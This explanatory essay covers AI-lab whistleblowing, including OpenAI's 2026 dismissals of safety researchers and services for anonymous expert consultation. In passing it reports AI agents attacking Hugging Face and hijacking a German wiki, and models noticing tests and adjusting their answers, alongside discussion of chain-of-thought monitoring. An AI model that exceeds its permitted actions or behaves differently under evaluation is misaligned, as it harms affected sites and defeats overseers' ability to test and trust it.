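She might also need the statistician's help to qualify for protection. "Reasonable cause" doesn't mean certainty, and the log may be enough. But a worker with weaker evidence may not know whether her suspicion is reasonable, and she can't safely ask the person who could tell her.

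### Should the law protect consultation?

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who co-wrote the two pieces on whistleblower law discussed above, would probably leave this gap open. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026, he wrote that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to external AI safety organisations and that such disclosures "probably shouldn't be" protected, as Nolan reports. He took no firm position on the dismissals because he didn't know what the researchers had shared or with whom.

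Bullock doesn't explain why in his post, but his earlier article with Arnold suggests a reason. They worried that too broad a law might let a disgruntled employee give important technical secrets to a competitor without penalty. The term "AI safety organisation" could cover almost any group, including a few people who hope to start an AI company of their own.

A much narrower rule could avoid that problem. The state could keep a list of approved experts who have no financial ties to AI companies and who face penalties if they leak. A worker could tell one of these experts, in confidence, only what the expert needs to know to help her decide whether to make a report. The rule could exclude model weights and designs. Anthropic's agreement with the evaluator METR has a somewhat similar limit. According to Hindustan Times, it lets staff share many kinds of information but not model architectures.

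The Defend Trade Secrets Act already protects some disclosures to lawyers, who are private individuals but have a professional duty of confidentiality and can lose their licences if they break it. If that is why the Act includes them, Congress could also protect disclosures to a statistician who had accepted similar duties. The objection to protecting disclosures to private individuals is therefore strongest when they have no such duties.

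Bullock's position looks better on accountability. An Attorney General answers to voters and courts, while a private group may answer mainly to its donors. A group that heard concerns from staff at every major company would also gain a lot of influence and might be tempted to use it. But an expert who only answers questions has far less power than a prosecutor, who can subpoena the company, so penalties for leaks and a ban on campaigning about individual cases might be enough to keep the group in check.

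Leaks are a more serious problem. Suppose each consultation has a 1% chance of causing one. If 200 workers each consulted an expert once a year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 87%. The 1% is invented, but any small risk adds up when many people take it. The harm depends on what leaks. News that a team ran a test ten times would embarrass the company, whereas the design of its next model could be worth billions to a rival. The risk of leaks is therefore a good reason to limit what workers can share, but a much weaker reason to forbid consultation altogether.

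The case for consultation is stronger on expertise. Wilson and colleagues say officials know so much less than AI companies partly because government is short of qualified technical staff. The Institute for Law & AI argues that California's Attorney General and its Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, both need access to specialists. It adds that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if a company has broken no law.

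If all 500 workers in the earlier example took their concerns straight to the Attorney General, four out of five reports would be false alarms. If they first asked the expert, who is right four times out of five, and reported only what he flagged, the Attorney General would receive 160 reports, half of them serious. An office with few specialists could handle that number much more easily. But 20 serious concerns would never reach the office, so no worker should have to get an expert's approval before she can report.

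Bullock could reply that the government should hire the experts. He and Arnold have already proposed a secure government office for AI whistleblowers, which could answer questions as well as receive accusations. The engineer would get a technical opinion from a listener the law already recognises. But California would have to compete with AI companies for staff, and legislators would need to protect workers who ask questions in good faith before they have reasonable cause to believe anything is wrong.

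The state could also hire outside specialists part-time, as public agencies often do, and bind them to the same secrecy as its own staff. The university statistician could then hear about the ten runs as an adviser to the Attorney General, although the engineer would still risk her job if she told him about them in a private conversation.

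## Asking an outside expert directly

An engineer who wants an outside statistician's opinion this week will probably have to ask him herself. Plenty of workers talk to outside experts. In a statement reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI says many of its researchers already work productively with independent safety organisations. But OpenAI has twice fired researchers in disputes over what they told people outside the company, and both times the researchers said such contact had been normal.

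### Why workers ask outsiders

One reason to ask an outsider is that they are independent of the company. The statistician doesn't need the launch to go ahead, and nobody at the company can give him a poor review for saying that nine missing runs look bad.

An independent expert may still have strong opinions. Ryan Greenblatt, whose conversations with OpenAI staff became the subject of the 2026 dispute, was then chief scientist at Redwood Research. According to Hindustan Times, he had publicly urged an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He had also drafted a proposal that companies should avoid building models whose reasoning people can't read. If a worker asked him about such a model, he would know a great deal about it but would probably dislike it.

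Another reason is that the right experts may be scattered across several organisations. In 2025, before either of them joined OpenAI, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak led a paper on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it answers. Their co-authors included Jasmine Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. When one of these specialists joins a company, most of the people who could check her work are still elsewhere.

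For some workers, outside contact is part of the job. Korbak became OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job" in a post included in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni was trying to broker a commitment between rival companies, which required talking to people at other organisations. Such workers may have to decide several times a week how much they can say.

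### Leopold Aschenbrenner's document

In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* cites a report that the company had investigated internally, but it wasn't clear what the two had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner had worked on the superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems much more capable than people.

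He gave his side that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures AI companies would need in future, which he had checked for sensitive material and then shared with three external researchers for feedback. When he asked OpenAI what was confidential in it, he said, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) by 2027 or 2028. He thought the line was harmless because OpenAI had already announced that it wanted to solve superalignment within four years.

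By this account, Aschenbrenner asked the three researchers for comments on a draft and didn't ask anyone to act on it. He and OpenAI disagreed about whether one line made this consultation a disclosure. OpenAI's position has some merit, since an outsider who guesses a date from a public announcement knows less than one who hears it from an employee. But the difference seems small, and a worker could easily miss it while checking a document for secrets.

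Aschenbrenner says OpenAI had other complaints too. According to the account that the blogger thezvi discusses in *OpenAI #8*, these included his contact with someone at a think tank and a private message he had written. He suspects that his warnings about security mattered more. In 2023 he had warned colleagues that the Chinese authorities could get hold of OpenAI's technology, according to Mediafax's Romanian news article *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026). He told Patel that he had also given board members a memo about security, and that OpenAI later cited it as the reason it dismissed him instead of giving him a warning.

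OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised did not lead to his departure, and that it disagreed with many of his later claims. This doesn't settle whether the document contained anything confidential, and most of what the public knows about it comes from Aschenbrenner, who has an obvious interest in describing it as harmless. If his description is right, though, his own check for sensitive material gave him little protection, because OpenAI judged the document by a stricter standard months after he had shared it.

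### The leak inquiry of 2026

The 2026 dispute began over how to build models. That summer, workers at several AI companies discussed new designs that could reason for longer while writing down fewer of the steps. Balesni posted a link in an OpenAI Slack channel to Greenblatt's proposal against such designs. The channel's two dozen members included Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist.

In August, Balesni and some colleagues wrote a similar proposal. Hindustan Times reports that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

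Korbak was in touch with Greenblatt for a different reason. METR had contracted Greenblatt to help interpret the logs of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. People at OpenAI already disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from viewing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR wouldn't get enough access.

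On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but made less of its thinking visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks OpenAI told staff it was investigating the leak.

Security staff called Balesni, Korbak and Wang into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the staff told him they suspected Greenblatt of the leak and wanted to read the researchers' Signal messages to Greenblatt. The staff saw that some of the researchers had set these messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI summoned all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. Korbak wrote that a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building.

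News of the dismissals broke on 1 October. On 8 October, the researchers published an open letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. OpenAI replied the next day that it had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described.

The three say that OpenAI gave each of them a different reason:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him that he had communicated with a third party "through unsanctioned channels". He also says that it objected to how he communicated with METR.
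- Balesni says OpenAI told him that he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property.
- Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email.

Wang's case may have little to do with outside experts. UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling* reports that she received access to the inbox for recruiting work and later asked the IT department to remove it.

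### What OpenAI and the researchers dispute

Both sides agree that some of the contact was on Signal and that OpenAI investigated before it dismissed anyone, but they dispute nearly everything that would help another worker decide what is safe.

| Question | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI dismiss them? | They broke clear policies on sensitive information, more than once | OpenAI used a pretext to punish them for speaking about safety or working with outsiders |
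| Did they share confidential information? | They mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures | They never shared confidential information with anyone outside |
| Was the outside contact authorised? | The misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator | They believe they stayed within their jobs and coordinated with board members and executives |
| Did Signal matter? | OpenAI had not approved it, but it was not the only reason | OpenAI's leaders cited disappearing messages to Balesni and Korbak as a reason |
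| What did Wang do wrong? | OpenAI had no problem with the access itself | She opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

OpenAI's answer about Wang is hard to interpret. It may mean that the company objected to how she used her access rather than to her having it, but she denies sharing the email's contents with anyone.

Nobody has said publicly what information the researchers allegedly shared. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, whereas Hindustan Times describes an inquiry into the designs of its models. The two accounts could refer to quite different information. TechCrunch asked OpenAI which policies the three had broken and got no direct answer, according to UA.News. Nor has anyone established who gave The Information its story, though the three researchers and Greenblatt all deny doing so.

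The disappearing messages don't settle much either. Korbak says that people throughout Silicon Valley consider them "basic security best practice", and someone who steals a phone can't read deleted messages. Suppose investigators think there is a 10% chance that a particular researcher leaked, and that 90% of leakers use disappearing messages. If 60% of innocent researchers use them too, finding them on his phone raises the chance to only about 14%. If just 10% of innocent researchers use them, the chance rises to 50%. These numbers are invented, but they show why it matters whether Korbak is right about how common disappearing messages are.

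The same messages could also have cleared him, but a researcher who deletes an innocent conversation can't show that it was innocent. OpenAI can also treat the use of a non-approved channel as misconduct, so he may have broken a rule whatever the messages contained.

It looks suspicious that OpenAI dismissed three people who had pushed for more openness about safety. But a company investigating a leak will probably start with the staff who talk to outsiders, and at an AI company many of those are safety researchers. An honest inquiry could therefore focus mainly on people like Korbak and Balesni even if nobody in charge minded their opinions. For the same reason, it could also pick out the wrong people.

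The researchers aren't certain of the motive. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Balesni wrote that part of him hoped it was "just a badly executed investigation", which he put down to paranoia and lack of sleep after a difficult summer. The public evidence fits three explanations about equally well: a badly executed investigation, deliberate retaliation, or a serious breach that OpenAI has good reason not to describe.

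Koch and two co-authors are much less forgiving in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026). They accuse OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissing people for doing so. But a company can authorise one conversation with METR and forbid another without contradicting itself. Their criticism of OpenAI's secrecy is stronger, because outsiders who don't know what the researchers shared cannot tell whether OpenAI was enforcing an old limit or inventing a new one.

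OpenAI may have learned to say less about why it dismisses people. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger thezvi writes that OpenAI told Aschenbrenner exactly which action had got him dismissed, and that this made the company look worse. He suggests this might have affected how it handled the later case. This is a guess, but a company's lawyers could well draw that lesson, and other staff would then find it harder to learn what to avoid.

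### Congress and the courts

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three fired safety researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. Constantin (2026), in *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*, reports that they wanted OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

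OpenAI's reply to the letter was due on 13 November. None appears to have become public by the start of December, though the company may have answered privately. The signatories were in the minority and couldn't force it to answer. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) point out in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that Democrats take control of both houses on 3 January 2027 and gain the power to subpoena. A committee could then demand the records of the inquiry, if its members still wanted them.

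None of the three researchers appears to have sued OpenAI. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November over its agents' attacks, not the dismissals. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's inquiries and answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has tested these claims. OpenAI says it has been transparent and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found.

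The case might eventually bring out documents about how OpenAI treats internal warnings, but it may never address what Balesni or Korbak told Greenblatt.

### Are OpenAI's staff now afraid to talk?

The three researchers say their dismissals have had a chilling effect. Korbak told reporters, in a story that Hindustan Times republished, that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders or raise safety concerns. Wang wrote that people at OpenAI were hearing "vague rumors" meant to discredit the three, according to KJZZ. Pamela Mishkin, who used to work at OpenAI, also thinks the dismissals will discourage dissent.

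This evidence is second-hand and comes from people who have a dispute with the company or have left it. Thezvi notes that people still at OpenAI had not commented. They may be afraid, but they may also believe OpenAI's account or think it improper to discuss former colleagues. Their silence is weak evidence for any of these explanations.

OpenAI replies that it encourages critical debate and has never dismissed an employee for raising concerns. It did evidently tolerate a good deal of public criticism from the three before their dismissal. In posts that thezvi collected, Balesni had said he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, and Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. However, colleagues who read those posts and then saw the three leave might conclude that the tolerance had ended.

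On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, as thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. This is good evidence that OpenAI didn't use the dismissals to abandon outside evaluation altogether, which the three had feared it would do. It doesn't show whether staff will speak frankly to the assessors, and Wang worries that staff "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

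A test of whether the dismissals had a chilling effect would have to separate permitted conversations from forbidden ones. If staff only stopped sending secrets to friends, OpenAI's rules would be working as intended. The effect would be chilling only if staff also stopped asking questions that the rules allow.

OpenAI could count how many staff ask for permission to consult an outsider each month. Suppose the number fell from 40 before the dismissals to 20 afterwards, while at a similar company it fell from 40 to 36. The general mood in the industry might explain four of the 20 missing requests, which would leave 16 to be explained by something that happened at OpenAI, most likely the dismissals.

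Even this could mislead, because someone who used to ring a friend at METR might now fill in a form first, so formal requests could rise while the total number of conversations fell. Outside assessors could help check this by recording how many staff refuse to talk to them or ask for a lawyer to be present. An anonymous survey would help too, provided OpenAI didn't run it.

Some chilling effect seems likely, because the dismissals were so public and OpenAI has not explained what conduct it was punishing. A worker who doesn't know which conversation was the problem may avoid all of them. Nobody appears to have published figures on how many workers have reacted this way, or for how long.

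### Why nobody can calculate the risk

The engineer can't work out from these cases how likely she is to lose her job if she asks the statistician. Three dismissals would be a rate of 3% if 100 OpenAI employees had discussed their work with outside researchers that year, and 0.3% if 1,000 had. OpenAI has not published how many did, and it isn't clear that all three dismissals should count, since Wang says the reason she was given was about email.

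Conversations that cause no trouble rarely become public, because a researcher who gets helpful advice from a professor has no reason to tell a newspaper. Some punishments also stay hidden, such as when a worker quietly loses a project or agrees to leave. The hidden conversations probably outnumber the hidden punishments by a wide margin, so the average risk is probably lower than it appears from the headlines. But that average is a poor guide to the risk for somebody who contacts a well-known critic by Signal during a leak inquiry.

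She may not be able to choose when she explains the conversation. An investigation into somebody else's leak could lead security staff to her phone, where they might find an old conversation with the statistician about repeated tests. She would then have to explain it to people looking for a leaker.

### Making outside contact safer

In their letter, the three researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with external safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". OpenAI says it agrees with the letter's recommendations, but its 9 October reply did not include these rules.

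A worker needs written authorisation to speak to an outside expert. Balesni says that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and Korbak says that talking to METR was his job, but neither could settle the dispute by pointing to a document that both sides accepted. A useful authorisation would specify the subject, the approved channel, an end date, and whether the worker may ask for advice or only answer the outsider's questions. The company could later withdraw it for future conversations without punishing people for past ones.

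The mandate should also name the outside contact and the role that person is acting in. Greenblatt worked for Redwood, helped METR as a contractor and had written a proposal that OpenAI staff were discussing. Permission to talk to him about one of these wouldn't obviously cover the others. The company should also name someone internal whom the worker can ask for permission before sending something.

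Clear categories of information matter because workers and companies can disagree about what is sensitive. Aschenbrenner says he checked his document, and according to the letter described by the Associated Press, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from his materials, but both relied on their own judgement. Anthropic's agreement with METR is better because it names the categories of information that staff should not share, such as model architectures.

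A similar rule might allow the engineer to tell a named statistician how often her team ran a test, how often the model failed and what the report says about it. It would forbid her to share the model's weights, its design or the test questions. With those facts, he could give her a much better answer, and leaking them would embarrass the company more than it would help a competitor.

Finally, the worker and the company both need a record of what the worker told the expert. An approved channel that keeps messages would let an innocent worker prove what she had said and let the company prove a real breach. It would also create another store of sensitive material for hackers to steal, and workers would speak less freely if their managers could read it. The company could limit both problems by encrypting the record and letting only a named reviewer open it, and only during a formal inquiry.

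None of this would have prevented the dispute over Wang's email, and a company could still break its own rules. Requiring a separate mandate for each conversation would also force the engineer to tell a manager what she wanted to discuss, possibly the same manager who ordered the ten runs. A standing mandate for everyone who runs safety tests would let her call the statistician without first disclosing that she had a concern.

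## Telling friends, journalists or the public

An engineer who has no permission to consult an outside statistician can still talk to her partner. According to AIWI's page for its advice service, *Third Opinion*, workers with a concern used to have to approach their close network, an expert or a journalist, and each choice risked leaking confidential information. AIWI is promoting its own alternative, but the point seems right. However, the risks of telling a partner are very different from those of telling a journalist.

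### Friends and partners

A partner can help without hearing any secrets. The engineer can tell him that something at work worries her, that she doesn't know whether she is right, and that she can't go into details. *How to Stay Healthy and Well*, a guide for people in conflict with frontier AI companies, recommends something similar. Its writer co-founded a support group called More Light after a company leader made a threat, according to the writer's own account. The writer's friends knew only vaguely about the stress, but helped by still including the writer in ordinary activities.

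If her partner asks what happened and she describes the log, she has disclosed it, and a court could generally make a friend or an unmarried partner testify about what she said. California usually lets spouses keep their confidential conversations out of evidence, but that wouldn't stop her company from dismissing her for telling her husband. The guide suggests talking to a licensed therapist, who has a legal duty of confidentiality. A therapist might help her sleep but probably couldn't help her interpret the nine missing runs.

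Many AI workers have friends in the field who might know. Staff from several companies already talk in encrypted chats and at private dinners. They also often move between rivals, according to *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted in Mint, so friends who were once colleagues can end up working for competitors. The ties can be closer than friendship. When the grant-maker Open Philanthropy announced its support for OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that its executive director lived with two OpenAI researchers and was engaged to the sister of one of them.

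This closeness makes the work less lonely, because a friend who has run similar tests will understand the problem. It also makes it easier for secrets to reach a competitor. Suppose the engineer tells a friend at a rival company that her team's model failed nine times, and his company then brings its own launch forward. Her company might suspect that he passed the news on, and he would struggle to prove that he hadn't. Such suspicions can lead to lawsuits. Mint reports that xAI sued an engineer who left for OpenAI, accusing him of taking confidential files.

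She should therefore ask whether he wants to know before she tells him. He may also know the people involved. A friend who once shared an office with her manager could be too quick to defend him or mention the conversation to him.

### Strangers who ask about work

OpenAI's security training makes new friends harder to trust. In one scenario, a spy regularly brings a child to a San Francisco playground, makes small talk with an OpenAI employee and asks about the employee's work. The company also warns staff about people who might offer them money, eavesdrop on them in cafes or try to seduce them, Mint reports, citing people familiar with the training. OpenAI tells staff not to wear the company's logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transport and to wipe their whiteboards in case spies have recruited the cleaners. Anthropic and Google have given their staff similar warnings.

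OpenAI started this training before the FBI arrested one of its engineers over a hidden recording device, and the precautions seem sensible. A worker who takes them seriously may hesitate to talk about work anywhere others could overhear, even though they don't forbid telling a partner about a bad week.

The father of one Anthropic employee says that his son and colleagues seldom discuss work after hours, and that his son finds it hard to know whom to trust at parties or when dating. This is an anonymous parent's impression, reported third-hand in World Journal's *黃仁勳防諜效應*, a Chinese-language article relaying a New York Post report. World Journal also presents the playground story as a real event, although the Wall Street Journal described it as a training scenario.

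*How to Stay Healthy and Well* similarly advises people in conflict with a company to be wary of anyone who takes a sudden, intense interest in their situation, however sympathetic, and to rely on friends they have known for years. An engineer who recently moved to San Francisco may not have any such friends nearby.

### Chatbots as confidants

A chatbot is available at any hour and has no connection to her manager. It can explain why repeated testing makes a pass more likely and help her prepare questions for a statistician, without her sharing the log. It may also make mistakes or agree with her too readily, so she shouldn't treat its answer as an independent expert's opinion.

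The company that runs a chatbot usually stores the conversations, and some of its staff may be able to read them, for example when investigating misuse. This is particularly awkward for AI workers. If an Anthropic engineer pastes the log into ChatGPT, she gives it to a competitor, and if she uses Claude, she leaves a record of her doubts with her own employer. A model that runs entirely on her own computer would avoid both problems, but she would still need permission to copy the log, and anyone who seized the computer could read what she typed.

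Investigators have already used this kind of record. FBI agents who seized devices in Dallas found 31 documents that their target had made with Claude to prepare for meetings with his lawyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026). In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that legal privilege didn't cover the documents, the first decision of its kind. The law firm Orrick's *Court Rules AI Conversations Are Not Privileged* (2026) explains that talking to an AI tool doesn't count as talking to a lawyer because the tool has no law licence.

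Other courts may rule differently, especially in civil cases. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* suggests that privilege might still cover a client's conversations with a chatbot if a lawyer directed the client to use it, or if it was a business version that promises confidentiality. But Bloomberg Government thinks the judge's reasoning extends to some business versions. The engineer might innocently use a chatbot to organise her thoughts before she sees a lawyer, roughly as the man in Dallas did, but she would do better to ask the lawyer before using one.

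### What a journalist can promise

A journalist could ask five statisticians the engineer's question in an afternoon without telling any of them who raised it. California also protects journalists from contempt of court if they refuse to reveal a source's name.

But a journalist is looking for a story, and a company hiding nine failed tests is a bigger story than an engineer wondering whether reruns are normal. A careful reporter would check whether the company had hidden the tests, and would normally ask it for comment before publishing. The company would then learn that someone had talked, even if the reporter decided there was nothing to publish. The engineer should therefore agree in writing how the reporter may use what she says, as *How to Stay Healthy and Well* advises, and do so before she says it.

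The guide also warns that a promise to withhold her name can't stop others from identifying her by context or elimination. Companies largely investigate leaks this way. They look for documents that contain the published facts, list who had access, and check who opened or forwarded them. They may then interview those people or, as OpenAI did in 2026, ask to look at their phones.

OpenAI has put considerable effort into finding employees who leak information. By early 2024 it had advertised for an "insider risk investigator" to analyse unusual activity, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information*. It has since also used a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents and employees' Slack messages and email, according to one unnamed person cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*. When a news article about OpenAI's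 internal affairs appears, the security team reportedly gives the text to this system, which suggests where the information came from and who could have seen it. It isn't clear whether the method has caught anyone.

Suppose a story mentions an unreleased model, its launch date and the ten test runs. Sixty people might know about the model, 20 about the date and 15 about the test runs, but only four might know about both the date and the test runs. The company could then narrow its search to those four, even though the reporter kept her promise of anonymity. Adding details makes a story more convincing, but it also makes the source easier to identify. The engineer could be among the four without having spoken to a reporter, because she opened the log to check her own concern.

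Many insiders talk to reporters anyway, sometimes after raising their concerns with the company's leaders. Five people told Reuters about years of internal warnings over OpenAI's security. According to The Indian Express's version of the story, some of the staff who gave those warnings concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. By then they didn't need a second opinion and wanted someone to act.

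### Blake Lemoine and the chatbot

In 2022, Google engineer Blake Lemoine told the press that LaMDA, an unreleased chatbot system, was sentient. Most experts rejected the claim. He had been testing LaMDA for discriminatory and hateful language, and reached that view after it talked to him about its rights and its fear of being switched off. He told The Washington Post that he had come to this conclusion as a priest rather than as a scientist, and had then tried to find experiments that would prove it.

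Blake Lemoine went to Google's executives first, sending them a document called "Is LaMDA Sentient?" in April 2022. Senior staff looked into his claims and dismissed them. He also invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA, and spoke to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee about what he considered unethical conduct at Google. In June, Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality policy. That month he told his story to the Washington Post and published an edited transcript of his conversations with LaMDA.

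Google fired him in July. It called his claims "wholly unfounded", said it had reviewed LaMDA 11 times, and accused him of persistently violating its employment and data security policies. Outside experts mostly agreed with Google about the chatbot. Gary Marcus called the idea "nonsense on stilts", and the linguist Emily Bender said people had not yet learned to stop imagining a mind behind machine-generated text. A system trained on vast amounts of human writing can write fluently about fear, especially when asked leading questions, whether or not it feels anything.

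Lemoine consulted his colleagues before he went public, but he didn't believe their answer. A worker might reasonably distrust an answer from her employer, and publishing the transcript did get him the opinion of experts who had no stake in Google. They told him much the same thing as his colleagues had, but by then he had given Google grounds to dismiss him. If he had first asked the same experts a general question, such as what would count as evidence that a chatbot has feelings, he could have heard their objections and kept his job. He might still have rejected their objections, however, and a consultation service can do little for someone who has already made up his mind.

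### What Jacob Coxon could say once he left

A worker who resigns can criticise her former company more freely, unless she has signed a non-disparagement agreement. Jacob Coxon did so when he left Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years building models there and at OpenAI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but "I hear the same people express fear privately".

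He could say this without publishing a test result or a model design. He also told Axios that models now routinely notice when someone is testing them and take this into account in their answers, again without describing a particular test. Will DePue, who resigned from OpenAI in April, similarly wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Both men were giving opinions about the industry. The engineer could resign and offer similar opinions, but her confidentiality agreement would still forbid her to mention the ten runs.

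Coxon lost his Anthropic shares because he left after four months and staff must stay six before they own any, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He kept his OpenAI shares, so he was better protected financially than someone leaving her first job. He accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, which counts against any suspicion that he wanted to slow down a competitor because he held OpenAI shares.

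Coxon's post drew more than 115 million views. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making models behave as people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Lemoine's colleagues had told him he was wrong, whereas Hubinger, one of Coxon's most senior colleagues, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger's reply is good evidence that Coxon described his colleagues' fears accurately, though those fears could still be mistaken.

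Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals, but he was worried that pressure to move fast could make teams cut corners. Admitting this makes him more credible, but his warning gave regulators no particular incident to investigate.

### False alarms and useful publicity

If a newspaper published the engineer's log and the first nine runs turned out to be software crashes, she would probably lose her job over a misunderstanding. Her company would get a week of bad press and might have to publish more of its test records to clear its name. The public would have worried about a harmless model and might pay less attention to the next warning.

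Suppose a regulator investigated such stories only as long as at least a third of them proved right. If all 500 workers in the earlier example went to the press, only a fifth of their stories would prove right, and the regulator would soon ignore them all, including the 100 correct ones. If the workers published only the concerns the expert had flagged, half would prove right, and the regulator would keep investigating.

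Real audiences may be more forgiving than this regulator. Lemoine's claim, for example, didn't make machine consciousness a disreputable subject. The philosopher David Chalmers discussed the case in a 2023 article and concluded that the language models of the time were probably not conscious but that their successors might be.

Some warnings are hard for outsiders to check. After OpenAI's board briefly removed Sam Altman in 2023, leaks linked the decision to fears about a powerful secret model called Q*, according to Futurism. In March 2024, OpenAI said a law firm's review had found no such safety concern behind the board's decision. The full report was never made public, so readers had to rely on either anonymous sources or the company's summary.

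However, publicity has changed what companies do, most clearly when OpenAI abandoned its exit agreements in 2024. It has also made OpenAI admit that a swarm of its agents hijacked a German wiki site in 2026. According to Nolan (2026), the company confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it with comments from unnamed employees, who had known for weeks.

In the autumn of 2026 critics got hold of Anthropic's draft federal AI bill, and the company promised to rewrite the part that would override state laws. Wiblin thinks such pressure works remarkably well for the effort it takes, but he concedes that the promised changes appeared to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches without letting them halt dangerous training. Coxon's effect is harder to measure. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the idea of pacing AI development after he resigned,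 as Hindustan Times notes, but the Hugging Face attack had already put them under pressure.

Journalists could show readers the exit agreement and the draft bill, and most people could see what was wrong with a lifelong ban on criticism. The engineer's log is much harder to understand. A newspaper that printed it would still need a statistician to explain whether the nine missing runs mattered, and the engineer would have risked her job before she knew the answer.

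## Getting expert advice without revealing confidential information

In December 2024, OAISIS, now the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), launched Third Opinion, a free service for people in roughly the engineer's position. It lets a worker ask outside experts a general question without telling them who she is or what she has seen.

### How Third Opinion works

The engineer would first write a question that contains nothing confidential, then submit it through an online form that opens only over Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from. The form runs on GlobaLeaks, open-source software that newsrooms use to receive anonymous tips. AIWI tells users to avoid work computers, to connect from a place they rarely visit, such as a café, and to have an AI model on their own computer rewrite the question to disguise their writing style. These precautions are sensible, but they may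 put off someone who only wants to know whether a report should list failed runs.

AIWI doesn't store email addresses, so it can't notify her when it has replied. She has to log in every day or two to check. AIWI then arranges a call over anonymous software to improve the question. She keeps her camera off and doesn't give her real name.

AIWI's website has an invented example of such a call. Tom's company doesn't publish its model evaluations, and he asks, "Should my lab publish their model evals?" On the call, the team replaces this with broader questions about what should determine whether a company publishes, when it shouldn't, and what leading companies have done in public. These questions could come from anyone, so they don't hint at what Tom's employer does, as his original question did, and they give the experts more to answer.

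AIWI recruits experts for each question rather than keeping a standing panel. The worker can suggest names, since she probably knows the field better than AIWI does. Experts see the question only after they promise to keep it confidential. They may let the question influence their research, but they can't say where they got the idea. By default the worker doesn't learn who the experts are, but she can insist that her question go only to people whose identity she knows.

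Making sure the experts are independent is harder. AIWI asks the worker only what type of organisation she works for. If it doesn't know whether she is at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, it has to exclude everyone with ties to either company or their rivals to be sure an expert is independent. That may rule out some of the people who understand the question best.

AIWI passes the answers to the worker and relays any follow-up questions. *Launching Third Opinion*, the announcement from December 2024, also mentions a possible Delphi round, in which experts usually answer separately, see one another's answers and then revise their own. The worker should ask for the first answers as well as the revised ones, because the revised ones are not independent.

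Finally, AIWI deletes the conversation. According to its website, this happens after 21 days of inactivity. The announcement gives the same rule in one place, but in another it gives the deadline as 21 days after the case ends. In Tom's example, the experts take about three weeks to reply, so an inactive conversation could be deleted before the answer arrives. AIWI's own work on a case presumably counts as activity, but a worker waiting for an answer would want to confirm that.

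### Has anyone used it?

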